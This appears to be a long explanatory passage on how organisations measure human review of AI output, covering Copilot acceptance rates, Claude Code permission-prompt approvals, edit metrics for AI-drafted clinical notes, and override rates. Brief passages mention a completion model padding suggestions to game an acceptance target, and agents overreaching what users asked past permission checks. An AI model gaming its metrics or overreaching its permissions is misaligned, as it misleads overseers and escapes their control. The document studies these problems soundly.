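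The length of suggestions also affects the acceptance rate. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at Zoominfo, a business data company, accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of its suggested lines. The accepted suggestions must therefore have been about 40% shorter, on average, than all the suggestions shown.

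With whole drafts, the main question is how to count edits. If an employee sends 40 of 100 drafted replies unchanged, edits and sends another 45, and discards 15, the acceptance rate is either 40% or 85%, depending on whether edited drafts count as accepted. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), about a coding assistant at Meta, argues that counting only unchanged suggestions understates a tool's benefits. However, counting edited drafts as accepted hides the errors that the employee found and fixed.

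Reviewers may also decline to give a verdict. In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers could approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment, and most reviews were comments. Approvals rose from 28% to 42% of all reviews, and from 71% to 88% of reviews that gave a verdict.

Agents that edit files directly may leave no acceptances to count. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics*, a guide to Copilot's usage data, explains that Copilot's agent doesn't wait for users to accept each edit. The guide's sample log contains 345 agent edits, 2,342 added lines and zero acceptances, which would give an acceptance rate of 0% even if the user kept every line. Other tools do have users accept or reject individual edits. For Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the *Claude Code activity breakdown* by the engineering analytics company Swarmia divides the number of file edits accepted by the number accepted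 or rejected. Swarmia warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines but produce a pull request of only ten.

### How acceptance became a standard figure

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub wanted to know which usage figures matched programmers' own sense of their productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot before its commercial release, and linked 2,047 responses to usage data. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings.

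The acceptance rate correlated with this average at 0.24, more strongly than any other measure Ziegler and colleagues tried. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes did not correlate with the average. This surprised them, because they had recorded how long suggestions lasted on the reasoning that accepting a bad one and deleting it later wastes time. They suggested that a rough suggestion a programmer can rework may be more valuable than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

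A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in acceptance account for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The study didn't measure whether people finished their work sooner or made fewer mistakes. It also found that users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during normal working hours and 23.5% at weekends. This probably reflects who was programming and what they were working on, rather than people relaxing at weekends, since those who normally worked on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they programmed at a weekend. A company that hires different people or starts a different kind of project could therefore see its acceptance rate change without anyone's trust in the tool changing.

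GitHub's publicity was less cautious. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a blog post about the study, described a "stark difference" in acceptance between users who reported the largest productivity gains and the rest. GitHub's *Research* (2024), a post about Copilot at the consulting firm Accenture, analysed adoption and counted a suggestion as a success if the developer accepted it.

Managers adopted the acceptance rate for practical reasons, some of which they described in *The rise* (2025), an article in LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. The rate was easy to record. Companies paying for licences wanted to know whether anyone used the tools, and a single percentage seemed to allow comparison between competing products. If developers rejected almost everything a new assistant suggested, managers had good reason to doubt its usefulness.

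Early on, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* called acceptance a good measure of product usage but said that productivity had to be measured separately. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time coding with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 also saved time compared with CodeLlama-7b, and programmers accepted 15% of its suggestions, significantly more than for CodeLlama-34b. Ranking these three models by acceptance rate would put CodeLlama-34b last, even though it saved time compared with CodeLlama-7b.

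By July 2025, Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the software analytics company DX, was advising against treating acceptance rate as a key sign of productivity. In DX's *AI acceptance rate*, she compared it to counting lines of code, an old measure of programmers' output that is easy to collect and misuse. She still thought acceptance rate was useful when a company is trying out a tool. Her main argument was that companies no longer needed to find out whether coding assistants worked at all. They now needed to know how much value the tools created and for whom, and they could learn little about that from acceptance rate.

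Software companies still offer managers this figure. GitHub's documentation recommends acceptance rate trends for answering "Do developers trust Copilot's output?" and treats a rising rate alongside steady daily use as a sign of growing trust. Its rollout guide lists acceptance, together with surveys and internal feedback, as a measure of whether developers trust the suggestions and work more efficiently. The formula supports reading the rate this way only if someone also checks whether the suggestions were right.

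### When acceptance becomes a target

Ziegler and colleagues warned that a developer whose faulty tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would probably not be more productive. They also described how a company could raise its acceptance rate without improving its product. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and users accept 27. The company then cuts each suggestion in half and shows the second half only to users who accept the first. If users make the same choices as before, they accept 54 of 127 suggestions. The rate rises from 27% to 43%, but users end up with the same code.

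GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It then began to optimise for the number of characters that users accept and keep as well. This led an early version of the model to write longer suggestions padded with unnecessary comments, and GitHub had to add rules to stop it.

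Users can also change their behaviour to suit the target. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog told LeadDev that pressure on developers could turn programming into a game of "accept more to show I'm productive", though he offered no data on how often this happens. A developer could easily do it by accepting a suggestion and deleting it a minute later. Anthropic's analytics dashboard for Claude Code shows managers both an acceptance rate and a count of accepted lines, and the line count doesn't subtract lines deleted later.

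An acceptance target above the AI's accuracy inflates the acceptance rate and pushes staff to accept errors. If a system is right 90% of the time and a manager expects staff to accept 95% of its outputs, they can meet the target only by accepting at least five errors in every 100 outputs. The most careful reviewers would miss the target and might appear to be resisting the technology.

### Permission prompts and plans in Claude Code

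In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). They can also have Claude write a plan before it edits anything, and they reject 39% of those plans.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets Claude run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Most of these rules appear to be broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. 62% of users had either used a mode that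 skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

The 97% covers only the prompts that still appear, so these settings affect it. When someone sets a rule for a command they always approve, those easy approvals leave the count and the rate falls. People who switch off prompts altogether also leave the count, and they may be the ones who would have approved everything. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate as 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise to 97%, which could reflect safer requests, less attention from users or a change in who still sees prompts.

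Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The rate alone doesn't support that conclusion, because if 97% of requests were harmless, careful users would also approve 97% of all requests.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how much an approval rate depends on the share of requests that overreach. People without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately approved 40.3% of those seven. If they approved all the legitimate actions, their overall approval rate was 77%. With the same behaviour, the rate would be 97% if only one request in 20 overreached.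 People who approve 97% of requests may therefore still be stopping six in ten of the requests they should stop, though they might become less watchful if bad requests were that rare.

Plans are easier to judge than permission prompts, so users' greater willingness to push back on plans doesn't prove that they approve prompts by reflex. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a permission prompt shows a command but not its effects on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A plan describes the intended work before it starts, when changing course is easy. It also matters more, because a wrong approach can spoil all the work that follows.

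Users can also reject a plan just to have it revised. Anthropic's documentation shows that the reject option is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change. If Anthropic counts each version of a plan separately, users could reject 39% of versions and still eventually approve every plan. For example, 100 decisions could consist of 39 requests for revisions and 61 approvals. Planning is also optional in many sessions, so the people who choose it may be those who most want a say in how the work is done.

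The two percentages also describe decisions of different sizes. Suppose a task involves 16 permission prompts and a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each, independently of the others. The user would then reject at least one command in 39% of such tasks (1 − 0.97¹⁶), which is the same as the rate at which users object to plans.

Other evidence supports the idea that people approve by reflex. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents didn't treat all requests alike. Only 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared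 with 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. These figures are self-reported, and approving a harmless request without close review does no damage.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by planting a dangerous command, which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught. Usage rates can't show whether people approve carefully or by reflex without data on how many real prompts users should have refused, and how many of those they did refuse. A breakdown by type of command would help, because users who approve file deletions as readily as test runs are probably not reading the prompts, but Anthropic published only the overall rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of developers' permission decisions, notes that researchers still know little about how people assess individual requests.

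Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures. Its article announces that an automated check will replace most permission prompts by default, and the case for this change is stronger if human approval looks worthless. The company also promotes the new mode as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption, which would increase use of a product it sells. The programmer Simon Willison, an outside commentator, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that people who have to keep confirming actions no longer do it safely. However, he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the new mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

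## Edits and the quality of corrections

When software stores both the AI's draft and the version the user sends, an organisation can compare them to see how much of the text changed, what kind of change the user made, and whether the text became more correct. A program can quickly measure how much changed, but judging correctness requires someone who knows what the text should have said.

### A long edit and a short one

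Suppose an AI system drafts this reply for a shop: "Dear Ms Lindgren, we have received your kettle and will refund £85 to your card." The customer's name is Lindgreen, and she paid £58.

Lena changes 85 to 58 and sends the reply. Omar adds the missing letter to the name but doesn't change the amount. He also adds three sentences at the end: "We are so sorry that it did not suit you. You will have the money within two days. Have a lovely weekend!" The promise of two days is wrong because the shop's refunds take five.

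Correction quality measures whether an edit removes a real error, leaves it in place or adds a new one. To score it, a checker first compares the AI draft with the order system and lists the draft's errors, ideally without seeing the edits. The checker then looks in the sent reply for those errors and any new ones.

errors in the final text = errors in the draft − errors removed + errors added

Some errors do more harm than others, so the checker can also rate each one from 0 to 5. Here the wrong amount gets 5, the false promise 2 and the misspelled name 1, which gives the draft a total of 6.

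| | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Characters changed | 2 | 107 |
| Errors removed | 1 | 1 |
| Errors left | 1 | 1 |
| Errors added | 0 | 1 |
| Errors in the sent reply | 1 | 2 |
| Total severity of those errors | 1 | 7 |

Omar more than doubled the length of the draft and made it slightly worse. Counting every edited draft in a log as a caught error would give him the same credit as Lena. So would scoring only the share of errors removed, which is 50% for both.

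Omar also made several kinds of edits. Fixing the name corrected a fact, and the apology and good wishes changed the style. His promise widened the scope of the reply, which had said nothing about timing. An edit can also change the logic of a text, such as by giving a different reason for refusing a refund. Sorting edits this way helps a developer see what users want from the drafts, but an edit that changes a fact may itself be wrong, as Lena's would have been if she had misread the order.

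The checker's list should include anything important that the draft left out. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

### Measuring the amount of editing

The character counts in the table are Levenshtein distances. A Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. It can exaggerate the work of moving text. Swapping two 300-character paragraphs takes a few seconds but can produce a distance of up to 600.

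Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a measure that treats moved and copied passages more leniently. It uses a method from file compression, LZ77, which reads a text from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the longest stretch that has already appeared earlier. If LZ stands for the number of pieces, the distance is

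d(draft → final) = LZ(draft followed by final) − LZ(draft)

A newly written paragraph adds many pieces, but one that the editor only moved adds about one, because the algorithm can copy it whole.

To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham timed four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 AI answers to accounting questions, with a reference text that contained the right information. They also used older data from five professional translators who had corrected 1,047 machine-translated segments. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the effort of correcting. It leaves out the minus signs that appear where a measure counts similarity instead of difference.

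| Measure | Accounting: time | Accounting: time, with reference text | Translation: time | Translation: keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.82–0.91 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.32–0.41 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Translation edit rate (changes by word) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26–0.38 | 0.35–0.56 |

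Devatine and Abraham calculated the second column of figures with the reference text attached to the draft, so that anything an expert pasted from it counted as copied. Compression distance did much better than the alternatives in this column. On the translations, it was no better than Levenshtein distance, possibly because the translators' program didn't support moving blocks of text. Levenshtein distance is simpler and is probably good enough for short replies with small changes.

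Even the best correlation, 0.81, leaves about a third of the variation in editing time unexplained. The editing time includes some reading, because timing started when the expert received the answer. If an expert checks every figure and finds nothing wrong, the distance is zero despite the effort of checking.

Measures of similarity in meaning can show that a paraphrase still follows the draft, but their scores would probably change little if someone replaced £85 with £58. They also need a baseline, because two people who write about the same subject will produce similar texts anyway.

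Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built such a baseline. They had 47 people complete two writing tasks about a short story, one of them with an AI suggestion on the screen. They compared every answer with the suggestion for that task, including answers from people who had never seen it. Similarity of meaning, on a scale up to 1, averaged 0.676 for answers written with the suggestion on screen and 0.642 for those written without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Without the second figure, the first might be mistaken for evidence that people had borrowed heavily.

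Other measures showed more influence. Overlap in vocabulary rose from 0.093 to 0.108, similarity of sentence structure from 0.025 to 0.042, and agreement in sentiment from 0.040 to 0.092. Most of the effect came from a task in which people saw a complete answer. When they saw only bullet points, only agreement in sentiment rose significantly. The tests were exploratory, and the differences in vocabulary and structure were only just significant.

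Of the 47 participants, 37 reported using the suggestion. Among those, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and 10 mentioned taking wording, so similarity scores may miss much of what people took. Welzel and Vincent call this reuse "adoption" and don't equate it with overreliance. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have adopted errors.

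### What clinicians change, and why

Many hospitals now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The clinician edits the draft and signs it, and the software can keep both versions.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Eight coders sorted 713 edits by subject, and one edit could have several subjects. Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 11.6% involved terminology and 7.2% language style.

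The coding scheme had no category for shortening or rearranging text, which the coders saw often, so these figures may make factual corrections look more common than they were. Deleting a sentence about a symptom counted as a symptom edit whether the sentence was false or merely wordy. The style category also included changes that alter the logic of a diagnosis, such as "due to" becoming "likely due to". Nobody checked whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so the study describes the kinds of edits without measuring their quality.

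In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same research group asked 30 clinicians at the hospital why they edited AI-drafted notes (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, and 26 wanted notes that looked professional and were quick to review. Adding the precision that their specialty requires and meeting billing, legal and evidence standards each came up in 25 interviews. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, partly as legal protection. A neurosurgeon described making sure that a note recorded earlier physical therapy, because insurers wouldn't approve an operation without it.

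An edit of this kind may be worth making even if every statement in the draft is true. The interviewers showed participants examples of common edits, which probably prompted some of their answers, so the counts don't measure how often each reason applies in practice.

### Few edits and many edits

A lightly edited draft may have been good, or the user may not have read it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report both edits and errors from a two-month trial of an AI scribe with 31 physicians in 2024. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in the 960 notes with usable data and left 14.9% of those notes unedited.

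The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and found that 18% left something out and 11.5% contained invented information. About 5% had an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. They had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts.

Taylor and colleagues didn't match edits to errors in individual notes. If the rated drafts were typical, 32% of all drafts had some fault, and anywhere from none to all of the 14.9% that went unedited could have been faulty. The share of unedited notes therefore doesn't show whether these physicians were careless.

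Physicians had no concerns about 68% of drafts but left only 14.9% unedited. Assuming again that the rated drafts were typical, physicians edited at least 53% of all drafts despite having no concerns about them. The share edited with no errors to correct could be lower, because physicians rated drafts of their own notes and may have missed errors.

Heavy editing is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect a careful user, a poor draft or a personal way of writing. In Taylor and colleagues' trial, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, although all used the same tool. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for family doctors, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Only three of these specialists took part, but their results fit the idea that a draft can need a lot of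 adapting without being wrong.

Personal differences between clinicians may also explain much of the editing of draft replies to patients. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected three expert replies to each of 40 patient messages and estimated how much editing a clinician would save by starting from a colleague's reply. Their score combines how much of the draft the clinician could keep with how much of the clinician's own reply the draft already covered. A colleague's reply would have saved 24% of the edits, and the best AI drafts would have saved 25–26%.

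By this measure, clinicians would rewrite most of a qualified colleague's message. The estimate assumes they would keep editing until the draft matched what they would have written themselves, but a busy clinician may well send a colleague's wording if it is adequate. Some of the differences also went beyond style. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while AI models without special instructions did so in 2%, and a missing question could matter medically.

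Edit figures also leave out drafts that nobody used. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of AI-drafted messages and preferred concise, informative drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). If people discard the drafts that need the most work, edits to the remaining drafts will make the system look better than it is. Even so, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials had to edit almost all the drafts they used.

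Some direct evidence shows that review improves clinical notes. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is a net result, so it doesn't show how many errors reviewers added. It may not apply to AI scribes, which summarise a conversation and can leave things out or invent them.

An organisation can find out what a low or high amount of editing means by having someone independently check a sample of drafts, then comparing the edits to faulty drafts with the edits to correct ones. A user who changes 9% of the words in both is probably editing for style. A user who leaves correct drafts alone and repairs the faulty ones is telling them apart, even if each repair changes only two characters. Users will leave some errors in place because they missed them, and others because writing the correction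 was too much trouble.

### Treatments next to the AI's suggestion

People can also adapt a recommendation without rewriting any text. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied this with 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

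Each physician treated four to six difficult cases on paper, choosing from 14 to 16 plans per case. They had AI advice for all but one case. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every plan beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's top rating.

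The plans formed a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Sivaraman and colleagues called a plan adjacent if it matched the AI's suggestion for one treatment and was one step away for the other. The table shows the choices of physicians who saw a single recommendation, and how often physicians without AI chose the same plans.

| Choice | Without AI | With the recommendation |
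|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Recommending a plan made physicians more likely to choose it, and this effect didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice. They chose adjacent plans less often when the advice was good and more often when it was poor. The increase with poor advice was not statistically significant alone (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was (p < 0.001). When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away.

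As a result, physicians with a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of their decisions, whereas they would have done so in 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. A log of only acceptances and overrides would not have shown how they did this, because it would have counted every adjacent plan as an override. The acceptances would have shown little sign that physicians could tell good advice from poor.

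Physicians chose optimally 56.3% of the time with the AI and 47.1% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the result doesn't prove that the AI helped. The study used only six cases, so the value of moving one step away may depend on where the best plans lay in those cases. With so few cases, the study could also have missed a real difference in how often physicians adopted good and poor recommendations.

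The format of the advice also seems to matter. Physicians who saw several options to consider chose one of the named plans more often than physicians without AI (38.5% compared with 15.6%), but showed no significant sign of distinguishing good advice from poor. They made the optimal choice 47.9% of the time.

### What happens to accepted code

Programmers often accept AI code and rework it later. Researchers can measure this by the share of accepted code that remains unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues checked ten minutes after acceptance, but open-source projects keep every version of their files, so researchers can follow code in them for months.

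*Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code written by AI agents and people in 215 open-source projects. When every pull request was weighted equally, developers modified agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate of human lines. Some other studies have found that agents' code lasts about as long as human code, and others have found that it is changed or removed sooner.

Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed code from the same 215 projects in 88 ways. The analyses differed, for example, in whether the unit was a line or a pull request, and in whether a renamed variable counted as a change. Code from agents supervised by a developer, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in almost every analysis.

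Whether developers modified code from Devin, an autonomous agent, sooner than human code depended on the statistical method. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that they did. Only three did after Rahman and colleagues accounted for commits that change many lines in a project at once, which is common. Randomly shuffling the labels produced about as many positive findings.

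Survival is also weak evidence of quality. A line may last because it is right or because nobody has looked at it since, and developers may change a good line to add a feature. An earlier study by Xia and Miller found that developers changed agents' code about as often as human code, but made corrective changes to it at 1.49 times the rate. Rahman and colleagues found that such results depend on how researchers identify corrections. Keyword searches matched human judgements poorly, while language models matched them about as well as two people's judgements matched each other.

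Neither survival nor edit distance measures how long the rework takes. In an early 2025 trial, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how long experienced open-source developers took on tasks with and without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). These times include reworking AI code, but they don't show how much of the delay the rework caused.

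In a second trial, which began in August 2025, developers returning from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones needed 4% less (METR, 2026). Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the real gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

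A developer may rewrite much of an agent's code and still finish sooner than without it. Some participants told METR that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. So even reliable timings wouldn't show how well they had corrected the code.

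## Overrides and interruptions

When people discard an AI output altogether, they leave no edits to examine, and an organisation may know only how often they do it. This override rate is ambiguous. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that its users accept everything. A high rate may mean that users are vigilant, that they distrust the system whatever it produces, or that the system is often wrong. The table shows four reviewers who each check 1,000 yes-or-no outputs.

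| Reviewer and system | Wrong outputs | All overrides | Overrides of wrong outputs | Overrides of right outputs | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good system | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Passive reviewer, poor system | 300 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Vigilant reviewer, poor system | 300 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| Distrustful reviewer, good system | 50 | 300 | 15 | 285 | 5% |

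A corrective override rejects a wrong output, and a detrimental override rejects a right one. The share of overrides that were right is the number of corrective overrides divided by the number of all overrides. For yes-or-no decisions, the two counts also give the effect on accuracy. If both are shares of all decisions,

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + corrective overrides − detrimental overrides

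The careful reviewer raises accuracy from 95% to 99%, and the distrustful one lowers it from 95% to 68%. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

The passive reviewer rejects one output in 20 without reading it, and the distrustful reviewer rejects three in ten at random. Neither uses any judgement, yet 30% of the passive reviewer's overrides are right, compared with 5% of the distrustful reviewer's. Random overrides are right as often as the AI is wrong, so the share of overrides that are right has to be compared with the AI's error rate. That share also doesn't count the errors a reviewer misses. Someone who rejects a single output in 1,000 and happens to be right scores 100%, so the catch rate, the proportion of the AI's errors that the reviewer rejects, matters too.

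The formula doesn't hold for tasks with more than two possible answers, or when people adopt part of the advice, as physicians did in the sepsis study.

### What made people override less

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, published in November 2026, participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials, so only about 32% of the overrides were right. Random overrides would have been right 25% of the time, because that was the AI's error rate. The participants were slightly better than chance at spotting wrong advice, but not nearly enough to justify overriding so often. They made the right decision in 63.9% of trials and would have reached 75% by always following the advice.

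The experiment varied how much of the AI's assessment people saw. For each listing, the researchers queried GPT-5.1 separately with the photographs, the technical specifications, and both together. They used the answer based on both as the advice. They randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays.

| Display | Override rate | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Share of overrides that were right | Final accuracy |
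|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35.1% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 31% | 61.8% |
| Advice and the two separate verdicts | 30.0% | 72.1% | 36.3% | 30% | 63.1% |
| Advice with a written explanation | 31.1% | 71.8% | 40.0% | 32% | 63.9% |
| Advice and both verdicts, all with explanations | 25.8% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 34% | 66.9% |

Participants' accuracy was about five percentage points higher with the fullest display than with the simplest. They followed correct advice 9.6 points more often, but they also accepted wrong advice 8.4 points more often. Accuracy still rose because the advice they saw was correct three times as often as it was wrong. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong, measured by d-prime calculated from these averages, rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38. Participants were mostly just agreeing with the AI more often. If they had been better judges of car prices than the AI,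 the same shift could have lowered their accuracy.

The drop in overrides of wrong advice is less certain than the rise in following correct advice. Responses to correct advice differed significantly across the four displays (p = 0.0008), while responses to wrong advice did not (p = 0.218), though there were only a third as many trials with wrong advice. When Mishra and colleagues compared everyone who saw the separate verdicts with everyone who didn't, the verdicts reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). Explanations had no clear effect on these overrides. They raised overall accuracy (p = 0.025, one-sided), but again there was no evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

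Showing the two verdicts separately affected people's decisions when the verdicts agreed, but changed almost nothing when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues had selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. People who could see the agreement still followed correct advice more often than people who could not (80.0% versus 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% versus 37.5%). Participants may have taken the two verdicts for independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

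The participants never learned whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't discover that agreement between the components' verdicts didn't predict correctness. Mishra and colleagues didn't record whether people looked at the separate verdicts, so they can't tell whether participants ignored conflicts or failed to notice them. In many real systems, disagreement between components does predict errors, and people might learn to use that signal.

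Overrides can also fall most where they are most needed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports a pilot study in which 121 people decided on 12 loan applications with help from an AI that was right about eight of them. Those who saw the predicted profit of each choice tended to follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong. The study was small and its results are preliminary.

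### How hospitals judge overrides

Hospitals have judged overrides case by case for decades. When a physician orders a drug, prescribing software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an excessive dose. This software typically applies fixed rules instead of a trained model. A physician overrides a warning by prescribing the drug anyway, which is the right decision if the warning doesn't apply to the patient or if the physician has a good reason to accept the risk.

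*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%.

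*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) describes how reviewers judge whether an override was appropriate. The 23 studies it covers found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%, but their data are from 2000 to 2017 and are now mostly of historical interest. Typically, a group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses writes criteria for each type of warning, based on guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers then compare the physician's stated reason with the patient's record and settle disagreements by discussion. In the studies that reported agreement between reviewers, kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.79 and 0.97.

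The reasons physicians gave most often were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". A reviewer can check past tolerance against the patient's history, but "will monitor" is a promise that a physician can select from a menu with little thought. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such reasons provided little information about alert fatigue, the tendency to overlook warnings when there are too many of them.

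An intensive care study from 2016 and 2017, included in Poly and colleagues' review, shows why the override rate is a poor guide to where the problems are.

| Type of warning | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers found appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

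If the hospital had started with the warnings with the highest override rate, it would have investigated the kidney warnings and found that most of the overrides were sound. Physicians rarely overrode the warnings about older patients, but they were usually wrong when they did.

Results for one type of warning don't carry over to other hospitals or patients. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers kidney warnings from 2009 to 2011. Physicians overrode 78.2% of them, and reviewers approved 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, another older study, reviewers approved 2.2% of the overrides of kidney-related suggestions to change a drug and 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug warnings. The rules and the reviewers' criteria differed between these studies,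 so the figures can't be used to rank the physicians.

The outpatient study also found that 40 of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the kidney warnings. These 40 overrode 90.5% of the warnings they received, while the others overrode an average of 70%. Prescribers who overrode most often made slightly fewer appropriate overrides than the rest. Receiving more warnings may have made them less attentive, but they may also have had more patients for whom the warnings were irrelevant.

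### When most warnings are irrelevant

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied medication warnings in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital, using data from 2019 and 2020. The warnings appeared as a line of text that physicians could ignore without clicking anything. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set the criteria and reviewed 382 warnings, including ones logged as heeded.

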